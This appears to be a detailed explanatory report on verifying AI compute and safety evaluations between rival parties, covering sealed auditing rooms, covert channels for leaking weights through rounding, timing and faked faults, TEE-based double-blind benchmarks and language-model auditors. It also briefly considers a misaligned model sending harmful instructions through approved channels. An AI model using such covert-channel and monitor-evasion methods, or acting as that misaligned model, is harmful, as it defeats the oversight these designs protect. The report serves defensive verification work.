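A verifier's questions may also be much more powerful than those in the experiments, where attackers could only ask a network to classify an input. If each parameter of the smaller network extracted in 2026 had 32 bits, about 130,000 ten-way answers could in theory have conveyed all the parameters, but the attack used about 40,000 times as many answers. A test program that runs directly on the weights would need far fewer, because it could return any chosen bit. If it could also read the training records, a cap of 40 verdicts would still let the verifier ask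 40 direct questions about who is in them. If the verifier keeps its test program secret, the prover cannot rule out such questions and can rely only on the cap.

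## An auditing room where rival computers must agree

A program that reads a model's weights can output any bit of them, so a prover who lets a verifier run such a program needs to see every answer before it leaves the building. Treaty proposals published in 2025 would confine these programs to a jointly inspected data centre, or build checks into network cables or chips. A 2026 design puts computers from rival governments in one sealed room and releases an answer only if all the computers produce it.

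### Treaty proposals of 2025

The jointly inspected site is Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre. Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification, one of which uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. They also consider measuring the activity of AI chips with analogue sensors, because a prover can pad its records. It might claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code containing computations it never carried out, and use the spare capacity for undeclared work.

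A verifier could reduce this padding by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy it takes. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) says no verifier can do this today. The energy also depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so the verifier's figure would never quite match the prover's.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can read everything going in and out. The hardware would sign claims about the chip's work, and the verifier would receive only those claims. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, both chips would erase their secrets, including the signing key. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

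Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, and decades of nuclear work never produced an electronic device that rival states both accepted. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that needs no such chip and could be fitted to existing data centres, though nobody has built the complete system. The paper's author, Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and published it in 2026 as a working draft so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

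### From one request to one disclosure

The draft assumes a worst case in which the prover and the verifier are each a government working with all of its companies. The prover wants to break the rules without getting caught, perhaps by using an approved model for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. The verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data. The AI chips sit in isolated groups, and each group can communicate with the outside world only through tapped cables.

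A user's request would pass through the system as follows:

1. The request enters through a tapped cable, and the reply leaves the same way.
2. The tap divides the traffic into slices and hashes each one, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes go to the prover and the verifier, who each record when they arrive.
4. The prover recalculates the hashes to check them. It keeps the plaintext and a "manifest" that says what each slice contains.
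5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to the auditing room.
6. The prover supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
7. Each computer in the room checks the plaintext against the hashes, puts the messages back together and runs the model again.
8. Each computer then screens the result. Was the model on the approved list, and was the use allowed?
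9. The computers compare their findings. If these are identical, a short disclosure leaves the room, and both sides get a copy.

The tap itself sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

If the plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails outright. If the model gives a different output the second time, the prover may have declared false settings or a different job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the computers disagree, the parties also investigate, and nothing leaves the room.

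The verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to pass future tests as well as present ones. But each recheck queries the same secrets again, so the parties would have to count it in the leakage budget.

### Trust without a shared chip

The room contains at least three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software, but they receive the same inputs and must produce identical outputs.

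Suppose the verifier's computer adds a stolen password to a disclosure. An optical splitter on its output cable gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover's computer has prepared the same disclosure independently, so the extra characters show up at once and the message goes no further. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

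A correct disclosure could still carry a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The prover therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again with its own laser, in batches or at random times. The prover could alter the disclosure during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's computer, which compares it with the original.

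Challenges enter the room through a one-way link. The verifier's end has a laser but no light sensor, and the room's end has a sensor but no laser. The prover also uses splitters to watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.

The "Secure Gateway Device", the hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the main cluster's cables, also removes hidden messages from the traffic. It overwrites the fields in network packets that the sender can fill freely, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. Predictable values would make connections easier to hijack, so the device uses random numbers that both sides generate jointly, much as Desmedt's sensor and host do. Both sides can use splitters to check that the device uses the agreed numbers in the agreed order.

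If the verifier has no fast AI chip that it trusts, Cankaya suggests using a small, simple computer to manage an untrusted one. The computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so a rigged chip can't copy the expected answer. The computer then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

These cross-checks assume that the computers do not share a flaw, because an attack that worked on all of them could make their false results match. An attacker could also rehearse in secret on a replica until the attack was reliable. Guards and random inspections would have to prevent tampering during construction and maintenance. The gateway also needs much faster hardware than its designers have tried. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built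 packet-cleaning equipment that runs at that speed, but one side would have to trust it.

### Why the computers need exact replay

Honest computers can also disagree. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier may struggle to reproduce an honest prover's results, because the results of large AI programs can depend on the type of chip and its random behaviour. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A language model calculates a huge number of these totals before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), and a small difference can occasionally change its choice.

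If the verifier tolerates these differences, a cheating prover can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past even a good statistical check. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the prover could export a one-terabyte model in less than three days if the cluster ran at full capacity and the prover controlled every output.

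Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya's study of two widely used programs for running language models, found that outputs repeat exactly under the same conditions, even without settings that slow the model down, except for operations whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. A computer with different chips could also simulate the original arithmetic, but so far this is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

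A critic of the draft objected that a single unpredictable component or a software update can prevent exact replay. The critic later accepted that this was less of a burden than expected for running finished models. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released deterministic software for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Training is harder to replay because each step depends on the one before, so a verifier can't re-run a random step without the exact state of the model at that point.

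### Where to run the computation again

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system. The verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic and challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message. The prover could repeat the computation in an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could repeat it in an enclosure the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

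Together with the other proposals, this gives six possible arrangements:

| Where the check takes place | What handles the plaintext | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Room with rival computers at the prover's site | Computers from all parties | Guarding a room at every data centre |
| Neutral data centre | Computers that both sides have inspected | Moving secrets safely to a shared building |
| Prover's computer in the verifier's enclosure | The prover's computer | Ruling out hidden sensors in the enclosure |
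| Verifier's computer in the prover's enclosure | The verifier's computer | Stopping it from sending out more than the verdict |
| Guarantee processor beside each AI chip | The guarantee processor | Finding a processor that both sides trust |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the prover's computer | Slow calculations |

Cankaya prefers rival computers for now and would switch to proofs if they became practical. Putting an auditing room in each data centre means that secrets don't leave the site, even in encrypted form, but each extra room is another place where they could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the parties would need a secure way to move the data.

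Some rules may not require such a detailed check. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that ordinary use of a model can be split into compartments, while training a leading model cannot. A verifier could then look for forbidden training by checking only whether the work was compartmentalised. This check would suit a ban on training, but it would not show whether someone had used an approved model for fraud.

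### Why a few bits from the room matter more

A cheating prover wants to smuggle the results of forbidden work out of the main cluster, while a spying verifier wants to get the prover's secrets out of the auditing room.

For the main cluster, Cankaya thinks that holding hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. Shielding, power-line filters and radio jamming would help. At one kilobit per second, exporting a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The same channel could carry about 60 tokens a second at 17 bits each, while the cluster of 200,000 chips could produce 400 million a second. A prover could still run a secret computation and send out a short but valuable answer, such as a yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore also monitor how the chips are used.

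In the auditing room, the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's plaintext, so a malicious program can search for the most valuable secret and send only that. Eight bits would be enough to show which of 256 known techniques a company used to train its best model, and Cankaya warns that even a single-digit number of bits could matter. But the room may need only three server racks, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

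A disclosure from the room can contain more than a pass or fail. In Cankaya's design, it might list the challenged hashes if the room finds no problem, or point to the hashes of suspicious data. Repeating a hash that the verifier chose gives the verifier no new information, even though a hash is often 256 bits long. Suppose a challenge covers 100 hashes. If the room can either clear them all or point to one, there are 101 possible disclosures, so each reveals at most about 6.7 bits. If the room can point to any combination, the limit is 100 bits. Letting the room choose the order in which it lists all 100 hashes could reveal up to 525 more bits, so both sides have to fix the order in advance.

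### What 3,000 clean audits prove

By the same sampling formula as for misreported records, 3,000 clean random audits give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of records break the rules. The size of the data centre makes no difference to this percentage, but it makes a big difference to the number of violations that could remain. Cankaya uses the example of a fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day:

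| Clean audits | Share of violations ruled out with 95% confidence | Requests a day at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 0.99% | 168 million |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 51 million |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | above 0.030% | 5.1 million |

Three thousand audits would therefore be likely to detect widespread cheating but would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request, which would have about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of selection. A month of clean daily audits would lower the limit to about 570,000 requests a day if violations continued at a steady rate. These figures also assume that the room detects every violation it audits. If it detected only 80%, the verifier would need 3,750 audits for the same confidence.

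The verifier would like a separate result for each record, but the prover would like the room to pool them into one verdict. There are also compromises:

| What the room releases | Ceiling on leakage | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 separate verdicts | 3,000 bits | Which records failed |
| 30 verdicts on groups of 100 | 30 bits | Which groups contain a failure |
| One pooled verdict | 1 bit | At least one record failed |
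| One pooled verdict, with a search after a fail | 11.6 bits | The location of one failed record |

In the last option, the room runs a binary search after a fail and finds one bad record within 12 further verdicts. There are 3,001 possible results (a clean pass or any one of 3,000 records), and log₂ 3,001 is about 11.6. An honest prover with a clean record would never go through this search.

False alarms make a pooled verdict harder to use. If the room wrongly flags one honest record in 10,000, a pool of 3,000 honest records fails 26% of the time. The parties could allow up to two flagged records in a pool, but 3,000 audits would detect a violation rate of 0.1% only 58% of the time. Raising the number of audits to 6,300 would restore the 95% chance of detection, and honest pools would fail only 2.6% of the time. The extra audits would take more computing but would not raise the ceiling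 on leakage.

### Leaking secrets by breaking down

The verifier's computer can signal the verifier outside by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The other computers disagree with it, so no disclosure leaves the room, and the verifier notices that one is missing. Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit and says the parties need to agree on a limit to the number of faults. The draft doesn't specify that limit and leaves open whether any leakage from faults is acceptable.

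One bit per fault is too low, because the computer can also choose which audit to spoil. Suppose the room releases 3,000 results one at a time, all the records are clean, and the parties allow up to three faults. The number of possible patterns is

1 + 3,000 + 4,498,500 + 4,495,501,000 = 4,500,002,501.

The terms count the ways to have zero, one, two or three faults. The ceiling is log₂ of the total, or about 32 bits, compared with three if each fault counted as one bit. A computer that used this channel every day could send out a 256-bit key in eight days.

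Cankaya and colleagues do count timing when they analyse a different fault, in which the prover's main cluster fakes a hardware failure. A reply of up to 8,000 tokens could break off after any of them, so each failure can carry about 13 bits. From the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3's training, they expect about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips. A prover that controlled the timing of all of them could smuggle out about one kilobit a day. The proposed defences are to look for unusual failure rates and, if necessary, to have the gateway add fake failures of its own.

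In the auditing room, the limit on faults has to allow for honest breakdowns. Suppose these happen at random, on average once in 3,000 audits, and the room carries out 3,000 audits a day:

| Faults allowed each day | Ceiling on leakage each day | Investigations a year with honest equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 bits | about 96 |
| 3 | 32.1 bits | about 7 |
| 5 | 50.8 bits | about 1 every five years |

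A strict daily limit on faults would cause constant investigations, while a generous one would let a computer send more messages. A yearly limit would also help, because honest equipment would produce about 365 faults a year, whereas a computer that used three faults a day to send messages would produce nearly 1,100.

Pooling also reduces this leak. If the room releases one verdict a day at a fixed time, the verifier sees a pass, a fail or nothing, so each day's result can reveal at most 1.6 bits. But if one audit in 3,000 has an accidental fault, at least one such fault would occur on 63% of days. The room would therefore have to repeat any faulty audit internally and withhold the verdict only if the computers kept disagreeing.

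A cheating prover can also exploit faults. It can program its computer to disagree whenever a record is about to fail, which stops the verdict from leaving the room. Suppose 0.1% of records break the rules and the parties ignore up to three faults a day. The prover could then block three failures, and the chance of detecting a violation in 3,000 audits would fall from 95% to 35%. The parties would therefore have to audit each affected record again until they got a result.

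Letting any two of the three computers outvote the third would stop either side from blocking a verdict alone. It would also remove the verifier's fault signal, if no one outside could tell whether the vote was unanimous. But the verifier would then have to trust that the third party wasn't working with the prover, and the prover would have to trust that it wasn't working with the verifier.

### Cheating, accident or bad judgement?

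A mismatch alone does not show whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit, the screening software misjudged an unusual case, or the prover cheated. Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence weakens if a cheat can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating. The draft calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive checks that continues until it identifies either an error or malice. It does not specify those checks.

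This gap matters because the design relies on deterrence. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary", who will cheat only if the risk is worth it. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. With a 20% chance of detection, for example, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. But the penalty only applies if the verifier can show that the prover cheated.

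Critics of the draft argue that AI programs screening for forbidden uses would produce so many false alarms that a cheat could hide among them. If the software wrongly flagged one honest record in 1,000, then 3,000 audits a day would produce about three false alarms. A prover that broke the rules in 0.1% of records would raise the daily number of flags to about six. Over 30 days, there would be about 180 flags instead of 90, a difference far too large to be chance. But a prover that cheated from the first day could make the higher rate look normal, so the parties would need to measure the software's error rate on known examples beforehand. Even then, the total would not show which flags were real.

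Some critics would start with cheaper, coarser checks, such as monitoring power or network data for signs that a cluster might be training a model. A suspicious reading would lead to an inspection and wouldn't have to prove anything by itself. In the draft, Cankaya responds to this kind of approach by pointing out that totals for training and use reveal little about whether a model was on the approved list or what people used it for. A coarse check could still provide an early warning while engineers develop the auditing room.

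A prover could also do its forbidden work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway isn't meant to cover undeclared computers, so inspectors would have to find them by other means, such as tracking chip sales. Training spread across several data centres is also difficult to monitor, because the links between them carry so much data. One proposal is to treat each site separately and check random samples of the traffic between sites.

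Critics also ask what would happen if the prover were honest but its AI system were misaligned. The model could send harmful instructions through approved channels, and the audit would confirm that the model had produced them. The screening software might detect that the instructions were harmful, but the threat of penalties against a government might not deter the model.

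## Benchmarks run inside sealed processors

An auditing room needs several clusters of computers because neither side trusts the other's chips. If both sides agree to trust one chip, a single rented computer is enough. It runs the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Researchers have run benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, in TEEs this way.

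### Two secrets in one test

In a benchmark, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret and the verifier wants to keep the questions secret. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested. Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models, and Trask and colleagues interpret the results as strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of them.

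An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service sends the developer the questions in plain text. Developers often promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't check. If the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights instead, someone might copy them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

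The two sides could also use an institution they both trust. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 scheme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests submitted models on data that their developers never see. A TEE replaces the institution with a chip and a program, and both sides can inspect the program.

### From a chip's key to a test result

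The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell whether a signature came from a genuine chip. A test then goes as follows:

1. One party rents the computer and starts the agreed software. The machine hashes each layer before running it, from the firmware up to the test program.
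2. The TEE creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the new public key and a random number from the party that asked for the report.
3. Each party checks the signature and its own random number. It compares the hashes with those it gets by building the same software from source code it has inspected.
4. If everything matches, each party encrypts its secret and sends it to the TEE. It also sends the decryption key, in a form that only this TEE can unlock.
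5. Once both parties have approved the code, the TEE runs the model on the questions. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key.
6. The result goes to whoever the parties agreed should receive it. The TEE shuts down and the temporary key disappears.

The random number prevents replay, as it does in TRIS. Including the new public key in the report ensures that the secrets go only to the TEE that the chip measured. The comparison in step 3 works only if the source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Otherwise a party would know that the TEE was running some fixed program, but not which one.

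A hash taken at the start may reveal little about what happens later. Trask and colleagues give the example of a TEE that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the chip signs the report. The agreed software therefore has to block logins and restrict outgoing messages.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. A developer's software for running the model can contain trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out sensitive passages, while a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot contact the network, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Hidden code can still affect the result, so the evaluator's questions are safest if only the evaluator receives it.

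### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested this approach on Amazon's cloud, using a type of TEE called Nitro Enclaves. It had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. The team therefore used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed copy on a GPU:

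| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. The prices in the table imply that the TEE costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE.

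Newer GPUs have their own TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to reduce the overhead to about five times, but did not measure it. Trask and colleagues did not measure it either, but cite a figure of less than 5% from NVIDIA, the manufacturer.

For each audit, the TEE releases one combined result and publishes a signed statement in a public log that links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Outsiders can then see that two models were given the same test, even though they can't see the test itself. The prototype used a model and benchmarks that anyone can download, so it had no real secrets to protect. It showed that the method works when everyone cooperates, but not that it would withstand an attack.

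### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the model and the test data were actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as the first such test of a proprietary model of this class. A 2024 trial with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

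The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation founded in January 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute carried out a separate test with its own secret prompts, designed to provoke answers that would be harmful in Singapore. Both organisations used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined for exchanging and approving code. AVERI's test ran on a computer in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

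| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and a confidential report from AVERI | The questions and the model's answers |
| AVERI | Its questions and the model's answers | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own questions and the model's answers | The weights |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. A diagram in the technical report shows only overall scores leaving the TEE, but the description of the test says AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, and the technical report doesn't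 give the number of questions.

The evaluators therefore received far more than a verdict. This need not have worried Google, since any customer can read the model's answers. But Google couldn't see what left the TEE, so it had to rely on the software to release only answers and not, for example, pieces of the weights.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. Google's software for running Gemini contained too many proprietary parts for the team to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only approved operations. Outsiders also could not rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has checked the build process.

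Trask and colleagues do not report any attempt to attack the system. The model was small and more than a year old, and Google already had a successor, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The largest models need many GPUs, and the team has not yet extended the method to a cluster. They say the main obstacle for now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not computing cost.

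### A score or a pass?

A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, from 0 to 1,000, so a score can reveal at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, compared with one for a pass or fail. Between a bare verdict and the full answers that AVERI received, there are several options. The table assumes 1,000 questions in ten equal categories:

| What leaves the TEE | Ceiling on leakage |
|---|---|
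| One pass or fail | 1 bit |
| One total score | 10 bits |
| A pass or fail for each category | 10 bits |
| A score for each category | 67 bits |
| Right or wrong for every question | 1,000 bits |
| Full answers of 300 tokens, at 17 bits a token | about 5 million bits |

Much of the information in a score reflects which questions happened to be in the test. If the evaluator starts with no idea how good the model is, so that every score seems equally likely, the score carries the full 10 bits. Only about 4.4 of those bits concern the model's general accuracy, and the other 5.6 reflect the particular questions drawn.

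A pass-or-fail verdict hides this uncertainty. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on general knowledge in three set-ups. They attributed the differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once. The scores show that it was borderline, but someone who saw only the verdicts might suspect cheating.

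A total score also doesn't show where a model fails. A model that answers 980 of 1,000 questions safely might have given two bad answers in each of ten categories, or 20 bad answers out of 100 about biological weapons and none on anything else, which would be much more worrying. Ten verdicts, one per category, could expose that weakness, and their ceiling is no higher than that of a total score.

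If the results for individual questions stay inside the sealed processor, the evaluator also can't check the marking. In the prototype, the marking program couldn't read roughly one in ten of the general-knowledge answers. Leaving those out raised the score from 51.4% to 57.4%. The total alone would not show whether an answer was wrong or was right but in the wrong format. A safety test has a similar problem, because a faulty model that returns only blank answers would never produce anything harmful. Evaluators need to read at least some of the answers to notice these problems or to find badly worded questions.

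The developer also learns something about the test from the result. It could rig a model to give bad answers to every question about a certain toxin, and the drop in the score would then suggest how many such questions the test contained. The developer would have to accept a worse score to learn this, and the number would be harder to infer if the test returned only a pass or fail.

Current guidance recommends reporting much more than a verdict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends describing each evaluation separately, including how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends sharing enough information for others to understand and trust the results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six things a reader needs to know: who the auditor was, what the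 test covered, which methods the auditor used, what access the auditor had, how the parties protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work.

Most of this can be public without exposing any model weights or test questions. A sealed test could come with a detailed description and a short result. The description would help outsiders judge how much to rely on a pass, though it can't make up for missing answers.

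### The tested model and the deployed model

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program was a good test. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It also says that experts invented the prompts and that results can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to be sure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings.

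In the pilot, AVERI's staff did the marking outside the TEE, so attestation didn't cover that either. Anyone relying on the findings has to trust AVERI's judgement and independence. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

A developer could also submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. A hash of the tested weights doesn't prevent this unless someone compares it with a hash of the weights that customers use. The design by Schnabl and colleagues makes this comparison by running the deployed model in a TEE too:

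1. The TEE downloads the audit's signed result from the public log.
2. The developer loads the model, and the TEE calculates its hash. If the hash differs from the one in the log, the TEE stops.
3. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the model's reply, along with a signed statement that links the reply to the prompt, the model and its audit result.

A user who received a harmful reply could show a regulator that a model with a passing score had produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court to prove that the car's model had passed its audit. Linking each reply to a tested model would also reveal honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But the provider would have to serve every customer from a TEE, which would have been extremely slow on the prototype's hardware.

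The prototype also allows a developer to audit a compressed model and deploy the original. A signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Their results were close on the toxic conversations, where the compressed model gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the original gave 13. On general knowledge, their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. To rely on the compressed model's result, a developer would need evidence that the two models are similar on the property being tested.

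Matching weights may not be enough either. The same model can behave differently if the developer changes its standing instructions or the filters on its replies. The hash would have to cover these too, and the developer would need a new audit after each significant change.

Trask and colleagues describe no link between the weights in the pilot and those that Google's customers used. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) mentions that a model may be improved or revised. An evaluator could send harmless public questions to both versions and compare the answers. This might reveal an accidental mix-up, but a developer that wanted to cheat could change only the model's answers to dangerous questions.

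### Trusting the chip maker and the cloud operator

The usual argument for trusted execution environments (TEEs) is that defeating one would require collusion between the chip maker, which controls the secrets behind the signatures, and the cloud operator, which controls the machine. An evaluator who thinks such collusion unlikely can trust the result.

In both trials, however, one company had more than one role. In the 2025 prototype, Amazon designed the TEE and ran the cloud. In the 2026 pilot, Google ran the cloud, owned the model under test, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role requires more trust in Google. Intel and NVIDIA still made the chips, but the evaluators relied on Google to guard the machine and to confirm that it was running the right software.

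Published weaknesses make it important who operates the computer. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a computer could defeat the TEEs on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those processors. An attacker who could forge an attestation could trick an evaluator into sending its questions to an unprotected machine.

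Intel (2025) replied that its TEEs were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. Software countermeasures could reduce the risk but would probably be expensive. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a customer trusts the cloud operator to keep the hardware physically secure, but it is less reassuring when the operator is the company being tested.

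Defenders of TEEs can point out that the realistic alternative is often a contract. Even under a contract, a developer that receives questions through its online service can misuse them by accident, for example by leaving them in a log that later becomes training data. A TEE largely prevents such accidents, and stealing the questions would take a deliberate attack on the hardware. Trask and colleagues add that the chip's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect, is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one evaluator. Evaluators can also refuse to use chips with outdated firmware.

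The protection needed depends on the secret. An evaluator can replace leaked questions, at a cost, but a developer can't take back stolen weights. Using a third party's cloud would prevent the developer from tampering with the machine, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights to that company's data center.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makes of TEE, so that outsiders can choose which one to trust. Suppose there are three makes, each with an independent 5% chance of being breakable. To forge matching results, someone would have to break all three, and the chance that they could is 1 in 8,000. But all three also hold the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one can leak them rises from 5% to 14%.

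## Language-model auditors that answer true or false

A program in a sealed processor can compare two hashes or mark a multiple-choice test because someone has defined in advance what counts as a match. Many claims about AI systems are less precisely defined. Suppose a developer says its software suspends any account that asks three times for help with a dangerous virus. A program could search the code for the word "suspend", but the word might appear only in a comment or in a function that never runs. Programmers could also write the same safeguard in thousands of ways, and a checking program might recognise only some of them. Someone has to read the code and judge whether it does what the developer describes.

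A human expert who did this would learn the code. In April 2026, Rowstron, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed Agentic Witnessing, a system that gives the job to a language model inside a TEE. The model can read the prover's files, but the verifier receives only one-word answers.

### From question to verdict

Three programs take part. The prover's program holds the files and hands them over on request. The auditor, a language model with some supporting software, runs in the TEE. The verifier's program, also built on a language model, breaks a broad question down into narrow ones that the auditor can answer in a word. An audit goes as follows:

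1. The prover issues a signed ticket that sets limits, for example 40 questions a session and 50 requests for data per question.
2. The auditor starts up in the TEE, and the other two check its attestation against its published source code.
3. The prover hashes every file and sends the auditor a signed list of the hashes.
4. The verifier asks a question.
5. The auditor investigates by listing files, searching them or reading them. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops.
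6. The auditor reaches a verdict, which the prover countersigns. A filter blocks everything except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error".
7. The verifier chooses its next question in the light of the answer.

The prover and the auditor both keep a running fingerprint of their conversation. It starts as a hash of the file list and the ticket, and each new request and reply updates it:

new hash = hash(previous hash, request, reply).

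Changing or deleting any entry would change every later hash, so neither side can rewrite the record unnoticed. At the end, the auditor writes a log of the questions, the data it received and the reasons for its verdicts. It encrypts the log so that only the prover can read it, and gives both sides a copy.

The countersignature gives the prover a kind of veto, because the prover sees each verdict before the verifier gets a certificate. The parties would need a rule for missing countersignatures, such as treating each one as a fail.

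### Trials on 21 research codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as if it were secret. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As a negative control, a second run gave the verifier a different paper, picked at random from the other 20. The verifier's program summed up the auditor's answers to each broad question in one word:

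| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
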